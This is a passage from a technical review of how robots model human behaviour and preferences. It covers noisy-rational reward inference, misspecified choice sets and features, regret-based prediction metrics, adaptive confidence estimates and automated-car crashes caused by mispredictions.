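| 0, 25, 50 or 75% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 75 or 100% (the truth) | 73% | 95% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

If the robot overestimates the options a person had, more demonstrations make it more certain of the wrong reward. If it assumes that she had no other options, it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that these are the worst cases when the person always picks her best option, and argue that learning nothing is the safer failure.

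They also show that waiting for the user to reveal her limits is impractical, because people trying to teach avoid their worst options. If she can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, the chance that she turns it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

They propose that the robot generate the alternatives itself and compare the demonstration only with similar or simpler motions, such as versions with small joystick errors added. Most of these spill more than she did, so her attempt looks like an effort to keep the cup upright. In simulations and a user study, this method inferred people's objectives better than existing ones. Its weakness is that it assumes people are trying even when they aren't. If someone tilts the cup on purpose to pour the coffee away, the robot may infer that they were trying to keep it upright.

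Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, seem to give the opposite advice, which is to assume a large choice set. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper packet, and the robot infers that she likes flashy packaging. They tested random choice sets in four simulated grids and measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. Wrongly assuming that the person had extra options raised the reward slightly, by 0.04 points on average, when the best action was available to her, but lowered it by 0.23 points when it wasn't. The average loss rose to 2.06 points, with a maximum of 24.7, when the robot also overlooked some of the options she did have.

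The person's skill explains much of the disagreement. A large choice set is fairly safe when the person is an expert but misleading when she is a beginner with a joystick. The two groups' results agree on the most harmful error in the table, which is leaving out the possibility that she could have spilled everything, so that her attempt looks like the worst available. Freedman and colleagues found their largest losses in cases of this kind, and Jonnavittula and Losey's remedy avoids them by adding worse alternatives.

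### Telling preferences from biases

These problems are harder because a robot cannot learn both how people choose and what they want from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this holds even if the robot prefers simple explanations, because three very simple explanations fit any behaviour. The person may have no preferences and just act this way, she may want to do exactly what she does at every moment, or she may want the opposite and always choose the worst action. Each explanation is about as short as a description of the behaviour itself.

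A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has to be longer because it includes their biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does for the person, some reward that fits their behaviour makes the robot's action at least half as bad as the worst one it could have taken.

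One possible reply is that simplicity depends on the description language, and the realistic explanation would be the shortest in some languages. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that any reasonable language can also express the three trivial explanations briefly. Another reply is that many biases may be sensible ways to use limited time and brainpower, which would tie the decision procedure to something other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice and assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

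A more practical response is to build particular biases into the model. In an essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and the probability returns to roughly its initial value. A model that also allows for a tendency to overvalue the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

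This works if the designers already know which bias to include. Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in starting from noisy rationality and letting a flexible model adapt to people's systematic errors. But Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues later found it difficult to learn general biases without prior knowledge. People seem able to infer each other's biases, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

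The result matters most for robots that act on someone's behalf. The competing explanations all predict the same behaviour, so a robot that only has to keep out of a person's way could use any of them. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many situations, but a robot meant to help him shouldn't offer him cigarettes.

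### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

The reassurance for robots that only predict people holds if they know what a person would do in every situation, but real robots have recordings of only some situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a wrong reward can fit those recordings very well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal but has small errors elsewhere might predict only 98, so choosing the more accurate model would mean choosing the wrong one.

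When a shortcut to the goal appears, the person takes it, but the more accurate model predicts that she will carry on with the task.

More detailed predictions might expose a wrong model earlier, for example by showing that a person works in a way that only makes sense if she has a particular goal in mind. Steinhardt and Evans take this objection seriously but doubt that it always holds. In language modelling, programs that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than programs built around it, although linguists had good reasons to think the structure was real.

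The robot may create the new situation itself. If it offers to do the boring task for her, a model in which she enjoys the task predicts that she will refuse. The planner of Sadigh and colleagues is particularly prone to this problem, because it may consider actions unlike any in the recordings. It favours actions whose predicted reactions best suit the robot's goal, even when those predictions are wrong.

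## From a wrong prediction to a collision or a stalled robot

The robot's planner picks the action with the lowest expected cost, so a wrong prediction does harm only if it changes which action the planner picks. The harm then depends on how much worse that action is than the one the robot should have taken.

### A left turn across traffic

Suppose an automated car is about to make an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An approaching driver seems to be slowing down to let the car through. Using invented numbers, turning has a cost of 0 if she gives way and 1,000 if she continues, because they collide. Waiting for her to pass has a cost of 10 whatever she does.

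If she continues with probability p, turning has an expected cost of 1,000 × p. This is less than 10 only when p is below 1%, so the car should turn only then. Suppose the model predicts 0.1% when the true probability is 5%. The planner calculates an expected cost of 1, so the car turns, but the true expected cost is 50. The table compares this error of 4.9 percentage points with two others of the same size.

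| Predicted p | True p | What the car does | Expected cost added by the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | Turns | 40 |
| 5% | 0.1% | Waits | 9 |
| 40% | 44.9% | Waits | 0 |

The last error is harmless because the car would have waited anyway. The threshold also depends on the stakes. In a car park, where the penalty for a bump might be only 100, the car should turn whenever p is below 10%, so predicting 0.1% instead of 5% would do no harm.

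A reward model can easily make the error in the first row. Suppose giving way is worth 6.9 points more to the driver than continuing. With only these two options, the noisy-rational formula gives a 0.1% chance that she continues if β = 1, and a 5% chance if β = 0.43. To be 95% confident from recordings that fewer than 1% of drivers continue, the designers would need about 300 similar encounters in which every driver gave way.

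### Robots that freeze

The penalty for waiting unnecessarily was only 9 in the table, but a car that overestimates p for every oncoming driver incurs it repeatedly and may never turn. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the same failure in robots that move through crowds and called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

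A robot may stall because it is too uncertain about where people will go. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within 2.8 metres of where she is now after two seconds. A robot that doesn't rely on predictions has to avoid that whole circle, which is 5.6 metres across, wider than most corridors. With several people nearby, the circles can merge and block every route. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

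But Trautman and Krause concluded that freezing has little to do with uncertainty or with how well each person's path is predicted. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide meets a row of people walking towards it with 40-centimetre gaps between them. Even with perfect predictions of where each person would walk if the robot weren't there, it would find no way through. People get through crowds like this because others make room for them, and a planner can't account for that if it predicts people's paths independently of the robot's.

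In a later article, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman and his co-authors argue that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating this cooperation. Their predictor considers the paths of the robot and the people together, including how they avoid each other. Better predictions of each person's path can still help in a half-empty corridor, where there is a free path. In a dense crowd, the robot has to count on people to move, and as with the left turn, it may run into someone if it overestimates their willingness to give way.

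### What an average error leaves out

Researchers often score a predictor by its average displacement error, the average distance between where it predicted people would be and where they went. In the left-turn example, a predictor that always predicts the driver will give way would be right in 95 of 100 encounters. Its average error could be small even though acting on its predictions would cause five collisions. The measure can also fail to reflect freezing, because it doesn't account for how much space the planner keeps clear around the predicted path. Two predictors with the same central path get the same score, even if one's predictions are so uncertain that the robot can't move.

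Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, give three examples of wrong predictions by an automated car. Predicting that parked cars will turn has no effect on its driving. Predicting that a stranded truck will move off leads to a collision, and predicting that nearby cars will change lanes makes it drive inefficiently. To tell these cases apart, they measure regret, which is how much better the robot could have done with hindsight:

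Regret = maxₐ R(a, h) − R(a_R, h)

Here h is what the people actually did, a_R is what the robot did, and the maximum is over every action a the robot could have taken. R is the robot's reward for its own task, not one inferred from people.

In the left-turn example, turning in front of a driver who continues has a regret of 990, because waiting would have cost 10 instead of 1,000. Waiting for a driver who gives way has a regret of 10, so the measure also counts unnecessary delays. If 5% of drivers continue, the average regret is 49.5 for always turning and 9.5 for always waiting. The difference is 40, the same as in the first row of the table. The regret from a single encounter can be misleading, because 95 of every 100 reckless turns would have no regret. The formula also keeps h fixed, although people might have reacted differently if the robot had done something else.

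Regret may not be comparable between situations. In one simulated scene, the car predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate, began a lane change and crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at a junction. The two decisions had similar regrets, 11.4 and 11.7, although Nakamura and colleagues consider the first worse. They therefore use the noisy-rational model's exponential formula to turn the rewards of the robot's possible actions into probabilities. They then subtract the probability of the action taken from that of the best action. On this measure, the crash scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

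When the rewards differ by more than 11 points, however, the action taken has a probability close to zero. The scores then nearly equal the probability of the best action, so they depend on how clearly that action stood out from the alternatives and hardly at all on how bad the outcome was. For example, adding near-copies of the best action would lower the score.

The researchers tested both versions of regret on 96 simulated 20-second driving scenes. Only 7 of the 20 scenes with the largest average error were also among those with the highest regret. In one scene, most of the error came from repeatedly predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, a mistake that didn't affect the car. The two versions agreed on 95% of scenes, so the probabilities made little difference here. Their main advantage is that they also work for planners without an explicit reward. On a small wheeled robot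 with such a planner, a harmless misprediction scored 0.05, and one that sent the robot into a pedestrian's path scored 0.31.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried high-regret scenes as training data. Their predictor was a neural network trained on recordings, with no reward model of other drivers. They retrained it on different sets of scenes and tested the car on three high-regret scenes that they had kept out of the training data.

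| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 | 0.013 |

The high-regret scenes reduced the collision cost by 65%, compared with 33% for the random ones, but regret fell by the same amount with both. Using all the scenes worked even better. The results are promising, but three test scenes are too few to establish how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

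### Wrong predictions on public roads

Official documents describe several crashes in which an automated car wrongly predicted another road user's motion. The documents don't establish that any of the cars used a learned reward, and Bajcsy's account suggests that companies often prefer pattern-based predictors. These cases therefore show the harm from failed prediction rather than from failed reward learning. Evidence about reward models comes from experiments such as the cup-stacking study, where the robot arm got in people's way, and from simulations in which a safety monitor relied on a wrong model and the robot crashed.

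The most serious case happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for its category. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's past positions.

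The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. With each change it lost the evidence that she was crossing, and it predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the crash.

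Other safeguards failed too. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to delay emergency braking by a second. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns a much less serious error. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software could wrongly predict how a vehicle towed like this would move, and recalled the software in 444 vehicles. Nobody was steering the pickup, so the error was more about how a vehicle moves than about what a driver wants. The second collision also shows that a whole fleet can share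 the same prediction error.

In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car crashed while making an unprotected left turn. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the car's path, so the car braked hard mid-turn. The vehicle went straight instead and hit the car's right rear side. The police considered the other driver mostly at fault. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, so an average prediction error would almost certainly hide it.

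Speed can determine whether a wrong prediction does harm. In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi was driving in Las Vegas when a car edged towards its lane from the side of the road. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi slowed down and steered right because its software predicted that the other car would keep going. The other car stopped, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction", and the company found that the problem arose only above 40 mph. A car needs only about 40% as much distance to brake from 25 mph as from 40 mph, so at the lower speed it has more room to recover from the same mistake.

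More recent recalls are harder to link to prediction. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers cars that moved sideways without leaving enough room for vehicles in the next lane. Avride attributed this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", but didn't say whether the software had mispredicted the other vehicles. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

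Excessive caution can also cause crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated sudden braking by Zoox vehicles and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. In one incident Zoox described, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a test vehicle. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the vehicle. A planner that assigns no penalty to braking leaves out this risk, as does the left-turn example, which gives waiting a fixed penalty of 10.

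## Noticing during an interaction that the model does not fit

Zoox blamed its Las Vegas crash on a prediction that was wrong and too confident. A robot can make such errors less dangerous by comparing people's behaviour with its predictions as it moves, and relying less on its model when the two disagree. Fisac and colleagues do this with the live estimate of β that they call model confidence. When this estimate falls, the predicted positions spread out and the quadcopter gives the walker more room.

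### Updating β after every step

The software keeps a short list of possible values of β, with a probability for each. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values, and Bajcsy got good results with five. All the values start out equally likely. When the walker takes action a in state s, the software updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule:

b′(β) = P(a | s; β) b(β) / Σᵦ̂ P(a | s; β̂) b(β̂)

Here b(β) and b′(β) are the probabilities of the value β before and after the observation. The noisy-rational formula gives P(a | s; β), and the sum in the denominator runs over every value β̂ on the list.

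Suppose the list contains only β = 1 and β = 0.1, equally likely at first, and the walker 10 metres from the door turns back. Turning back has a probability of 1.3% under β = 1 and 26% under β = 0.1. The probability that β = 1 therefore falls to 0.013 / (0.013 + 0.26), or about 5%. To predict her next move, the software averages the predictions made under each value, weighted by the values' probabilities.

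| | Before she turns back | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that β = 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Next move: straight to the door | 55% | 40% |
| Next move: veering to one side | 31% | 35% |
| Next move: turning back | 14% | 25% |

Confidence returns more slowly, because a move straight towards the door is only 1.9 times as probable under β = 1 as under β = 0.1. It takes five such moves to make the odds roughly even again.

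A long run of predictable behaviour could make the robot slow to notice a change. After 20 direct moves, the odds in favour of β = 1 would be about 240,000 to one, and she would have to turn back five times before β = 0.1 became the more likely value. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by making the software gradually forget old evidence. In Bajcsy's version, it mixes a little of the initial distribution b₀ back in before each new observation:

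b(β) = (1 − ε) b′(β) + ε b₀(β)

The number ε is the assumed chance that β has changed since the last step. If ε is 0.1, the probability of β = 1 levels off at about 94% no matter how long she walks straight, and a single turn brings it down to 31%.

Forgetting also limits how confident the robot can become. In this example, the predicted chance that she turns back never falls below about 4%, so a planner with a 1% limit would never treat the space behind her as free.

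### How uncertainty changes the flight path

The software calculates a map of the walker's future positions for each value of β and averages the maps in the same way. In Bajcsy's illustrations, a β of 10 puts almost all the probability in a few places on the way to the target, while a β of 0.05 spreads it over much of the circle that the walker could reach. When someone turned to avoid a spill, the averaged map widened but still pointed towards the known target.

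The planner's 1% limit applies to the chance that she is inside a collision zone, a square 30 centimetres wide. The planner enlarges this zone by the farthest the quadcopter could stray from its planned path, a distance that a method called FaSTrack calculates in advance.

A wider prediction doesn't always make the planner more cautious, though. Without the extra margin, the zone covers 0.09 square metres. If the walker were equally likely to be anywhere in an area larger than 9 square metres, no quadcopter position would exceed the 1% limit. At 1 metre per second, the circle she can reach grows to that size in 1.7 seconds. The planner could then accept a path through the middle of the circle, because she is unlikely to be at any particular point. Bajcsy's maps show a related effect, where the share of the reachable circle above the limit shrinks as the prediction extends further ahead.

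### What happened in 48 recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They replayed the walks in a simulation where a quadcopter crossed the same space to reach its own target. They compared the adaptive method with two fixed values of β, 0.05 and 10, and measured how close the quadcopter came to the walker and how long it took to reach its target.

| Setting | Closest distance to the walker | Quadcopter's travel time |
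|---|---|---|
| Known target, clear path | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Coffee spill missing from the robot's model | Greater with adaptive β | Shorter with adaptive β |
| Two known targets, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive β |

Adaptation therefore kept the quadcopter farther from people only in the spill setting. The model also clearly failed when people walked to an unknown target, but there adaptation only made the quadcopter faster.

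In the spill setting, even the robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the adaptive one did, which is surprising for a robot that should be cautious. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this. The robot's predictions may have been so spread out that risky paths fell below the 1% limit.

The two fixed values are also extreme. In the door example, the predicted probability of turning back is practically zero with a β of 10 and 30% with a β of 0.05, which is almost the same as for the other moves. A fixed value in between might have performed nearly as well as the adaptive method, but the researchers didn't test one.

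Bajcsy gives an example of overconfidence. With β fixed at 20, the software kept predicting that a person would walk straight to the target even after they had turned to avoid a spill. The quadcopter collided with the person or narrowly missed them (the thesis describes it both ways). With adaptive β, it made a small course correction and kept clear.

### Whether the path is as safe as the limit suggests

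Fisac and colleagues describe the resulting flight paths as "collision-free with arbitrarily high probability", which is a stronger claim than their calculation supports. The limit should apply to the chance of a collision at some point during the flight, but the planner checks each moment separately and uses the highest risk it finds.

Suppose a flight path crosses three routes that the walker might take, at three different times, and each crossing carries a 0.8% risk. She can take only one route, so the risks add up to 2.4%, but the planner uses 0.8% and accepts the path.

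Treating the moments as independent would instead overestimate the risk. If someone has a 0.5% chance of standing in the quadcopter's way throughout a one-second pass, the true risk is 0.5%, but a planner that checked 100 moments and treated them as independent would calculate 39%. An exact answer would require the probability of every complete path the person could take, which would take too long to calculate in flight.

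Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic and rely on replanning to compensate. As the walker approaches, the predictions become more precise, and the planner can abandon a path that is now too risky. This works only if a safe path still exists. In their example, the planner limits the quadcopter to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, about a quarter of the walker's speed, so it can't outrun her. Bajcsy concedes that the method offers no strong safety certificate, and that even a guarantee for one plan wouldn't ensure that the robot could find another safe plan later.

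The margin for straying off course is conservative, because the quadcopter rarely strays as far as the worst case, but the calculated risk could still be higher or lower than the real one. The experiment's 48 walks are too few to show which. Even if none had led to a collision, the true collision rate could have been as high as 6%.

Fisac and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the walker ignores a small quadcopter, and point out that any effort she makes to avoid it is a bonus. But if she steps aside because of the quadcopter, the robot's model can't explain her detour, and the robot becomes less confident in that model. The extra caution might do little harm in an open room, but in a crowd it could contribute to the freezing problem. The replayed walks couldn't show either effect, because the quadcopter was simulated and the recorded people could not react to it.

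*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a way to account for the interaction between a person and a robot that control the same machine. The software estimates how many steps ahead the person reasons about the robot's choices, instead of estimating β. It compares the machine's movements with those predicted for each level of reasoning, and gives old errors less and less weight. So far, this method has worked only in simulations.

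### Noise, a new goal or a missing feature

A low β shows that the model fits badly, but not why. The walker may be pacing while on the phone, heading for an unfamiliar place or stepping around a spill. Each could produce the same estimate, but the best response differs. If she is pacing, wide predictions make sense until the call ends. If she has a new goal, the robot should find out what it is and make confident predictions again. If she is avoiding a spill, the old prediction will be right again once she has passed it.

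Lowering β can only make the predicted probabilities more even. In the three-action example, even β = 0 gives turning back a probability of only one third, however many times she does it. This prediction is good enough for a robot that only needs to keep clear of her, but not for one that has to meet her or hand her something. Other researchers have used the same idea to decide how much a robot should learn from a person's correction and when a safety monitor should protect a larger area. The reason for the misfit can matter more in these uses.

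One way to recognise a new goal is to estimate the goal and β together. The software then keeps a probability for every combination of the two, so a change of direction can be attributed either to a move towards another known target or to a failure of the model. Fisac and colleagues suggest this for short lists of goals. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) similarly estimates the current goal along with a parameter, much like β, that earlier methods usually fixed in advance. Its numerical experiments include changes of goal.

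The calculation grows quickly with the number of goals and people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) speed it up by simulating 8,192 copies of each person. They sample a goal and a β for each copy from the current probabilities, then move it forward by sampling actions from the noisy-rational model. The copies' end positions form the map of where the person is likely to be. A graphics processor moves all the copies at once, so it can update the predictions for one person about 125 times a second.

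Lu and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot and up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people and 21 possible goals, the predictions updated 11 times a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. At first the robot was too cautious because the predictions filled most of the free space. They therefore excluded fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This freed up space but could make the robot slow to anticipate someone suddenly setting off.

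The robot still had near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also saw people adjust their movements to the robot, which the model doesn't account for. Their planner penalised paths only when the collision probability reached 10%, ten times the limit in the quadcopter study. If the planner found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept following its previous one. The tests show that the method can run among several people, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often near misses happened or compare the robot with one that used a fixed β.

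In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot treats misfit as a sign that the person has changed her goal. A person and a robot take turns cooking one of up to 30 recipes. The robot tracks several subsets of her past actions and checks whether each could belong to a known recipe. If she has been making a salad and reaches for chocolate, the robot may find no recipe that fits any of the subsets, in which case it concludes that she has switched recipes.

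It then works out which earlier steps might still be useful, favouring common ones, such as chopping fruit, because they are more likely to belong to the new recipe too. On its own turn, it chooses actions that would help with many of the remaining recipes. This leaves her the more distinctive steps, which reveal what she is making. The method identified new goals faster than three alternatives and shortened the task.

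The method needs a complete list of goals. If she picks up the chocolate by mistake or is making something that isn't on the list, the robot may still conclude that she has switched to a known recipe. The quadcopter, by contrast, detects that something is wrong but can't identify an unfamiliar goal. Neither method can recognise a missing feature, such as an allergy that makes her avoid one ingredient.

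### How late the warning comes

A robot has to see some unexpected behaviour before it can lose confidence in its model of a person, and by then it may be too close to them. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculated the shortest time this loss of confidence can take. It treated the robot's beliefs as a system that the person's movements steer, and searched for the movements that would most quickly lead the robot to conclude that its model was wrong.

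In their example, someone walks through a bookshop at 0.6 metres per second, and the robot predicts that she will head for the door. It observes her every 0.45 seconds and initially assigns equal probability to β = 1 and β = 0. It needs two to six observations, or 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, to reach 90% confidence in β = 0, depending on where she starts. She can walk 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds.

These are the fastest possible times, so a real person would usually take longer to reveal the problem. The robot also detects it later if it starts out confident in its model. In the open space near the door, she can show that she isn't leaving by walking directly away. In a cramped corner, the only ways out may be consistent with both heading to the door and heading somewhere else. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend extra caution in confined spaces, where a robot also has the least room to keep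 its distance.

A robot can sometimes plan for the time it needs to learn what a person will do. In a simulation by the same researchers, an automated car turned left while an oncoming driver either went straight or turned left herself. The car guarded against both possibilities until the latest time by which it should have learned what she was doing, then followed a plan for that case.

| When the car stopped protecting against both | Average distance left to its goal | Average smallest gap between cars |
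|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.9 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | 6.1 m | −0.76 m |
| After the calculated worst-case time | 3.4 m | 0.55 m |

The last two rows are for equal starting odds on the two manoeuvres, and a negative gap means the cars overlapped. Waiting for the calculated time got the car much closer to its goal and avoided the failures caused by committing too early, although the gap varied a lot between runs. But the calculation assumes the driver is making one of two known manoeuvres and takes only actions that are reasonably likely for that manoeuvre, so it gives no deadline for noticing something the model doesn't include.

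Reacting to weaker evidence would bring earlier warnings but also more false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) studies this trade-off in traffic with a detector that needs no reward model. The detector compares where a neural network predicted vehicles would go with where they went. Large errors are normal in busy traffic, so the detector learns the usual pattern of small and large errors and keeps a running total of departures from it. It raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold.

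Guo and Su prove that as the threshold rises, a bound on the average delay grows in proportion to it, while a lower bound on the average time between false alarms grows exponentially. They tested the detector by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre, which more than doubled the prediction errors. At similar false-alarm rates, it detected the change 15–35% faster than the best competing method, but in one comparison it took about 17 time steps. The detector also can't score a prediction of several seconds until the vehicle's actual path is known, whereas the β update needs only the next action.

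When Guo and Su set the detector to catch 95% of the altered cases, it also wrongly flagged 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in dense city traffic. An automated car that braked at every alarm could contribute to rear-end collisions, as Zoox's vehicles did.

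## Corrections made for reasons the robot cannot represent

When a robot that learns from people's corrections misreads one, the error can affect everything it does afterwards, whereas a quadcopter that misreads a detour makes bad predictions for only a few seconds. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup past a woman. She pushes the arm away because she wants it farther from her body, but the robot has a feature for distance to the table and none for distance to people. Her push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot concludes that she wants the cup kept low and moves closer to the table.

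The mistake follows from the standard way of learning from a push. The software works out how the push would bend the rest of the planned path, then compares the features of the two paths:

new θ = θ − α (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Φ lists the total of each feature along a path, and α sets how far the weights move. The rule subtracts because the features here measure costs, such as height above the table. If the bent path is lower, the height total falls and the rule raises the penalty on height, even if she wasn't thinking about height.

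### Which hypothesis is right, and whether any is

Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights, instead of a single best guess, doesn't solve this problem, because the probabilities have to add up to one even if every set is wrong.

Suppose the robot considers two possible preferences, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop, and gives each a probability of 50%. The woman can guide the arm along a low path, a path around the laptop or a path around her body. Under each preference, the path that matches it has a penalty of 0 and the path that matches the other preference has a penalty of 2. The path around her body has a penalty of 2 under the table preference and 3 under the laptop preference. With β = 2, the noisy-rational formula gives that path a probability of 1.8% under the table preference and 0.2% under the laptop preference. Both preferences explain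 the path poorly, but the table preference makes it about seven times as likely. When she guides the arm around her body, the robot therefore becomes 88% sure that she wants the cup near the table. If she does it again, the robot becomes 98% sure.

In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues give the robot a way to doubt all its hypotheses at once. They treat β as model confidence, as in the quadcopter study, and estimate it together with the weights:

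b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) b(θ, β)

Here u is what the person did, and b and b′ are the robot's beliefs before and after seeing it. In the example, the robot now also considers β = 0, which makes all three paths equally likely. The four combinations start with a probability of 25% each. After one demonstration of a path around her body, their probabilities are as follows.

| | Wants the cup near the table | Wants it away from the laptop |
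|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| β = 0 | 48.5% | 48.5% |

The robot now puts 97% of its belief on β = 0, and its estimate of what she wants has hardly moved from 50%. A low β for every θ indicates misspecification. If she had taken the low path instead, the joint probability of β = 2 and the table preference would have risen to 58%. Because β depends on the scale of the reward, comparing it across values of θ is fair only if all the sets of weights have the same overall size.

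How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask when it is collaborating with the person, or ignore the input when it already has a well-defined task. It could also plan using its whole belief, and so learn from each input in proportion to its confidence.

### Judging a single push

Calculating the joint belief takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. The 2018 paper therefore uses a shortcut, based on the idea that people don't waste effort. The software finds the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one:

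β̂ = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u lists the turning forces that the real push causes at the arm's joints, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of forces in the list, and ‖u‖² measures effort. To simplify, suppose the push is a single force. If the woman pushes sideways with a force of 10 and accidentally downwards with a force of 2, her effort is 104. A purely downward push of 2 would have lowered the cup just as much with an effort of 4, so the difference is 100. Someone who wanted the cup lower might push downwards with a force of 2 and accidentally sideways with a force of 0.5. The difference would then be only 0.25, and β̂ would be 400 times as high.

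To interpret β̂, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and measured how often each value arose when the robot had the relevant feature and when it didn't. The software uses these two distributions, along with how well the weights fit the bent path, to calculate p, the probability that the push concerned a feature the robot has. It then multiplies the standard update by p, so the robot learns as usual when p = 1 and doesn't change its weights when p = 0.

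### What 12 people's demonstrations showed

For the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The software compared each demonstration with 1,500 other paths, using 19 sets of weights and nine values of β.

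| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right preference, with high confidence in 10 of 12 cases |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every preference |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | In some cases, high confidence that the laptop was the reason |
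| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

The third row is the worrying one because some people's routes around their own body, from the new position, also kept well clear of the laptop, so the robot's explanation fit well but was wrong. Others took the shortest route that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly lost confidence. Combining all 12 demonstrations also lowered its confidence, but the laptop remained the leading explanation. In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, a short summary of the work, Bobu (2020) writes that poorly explained demonstrations always led to low confidence, which the third row contradicts.

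The last row shows the opposite error, in which the robot has low confidence in a preference it can represent. The robot's table feature adds up the cup's height along the whole path, so the ideal path drops straight to the table and stays there. People lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated their motion as noise.

### Pushing a robot that learns

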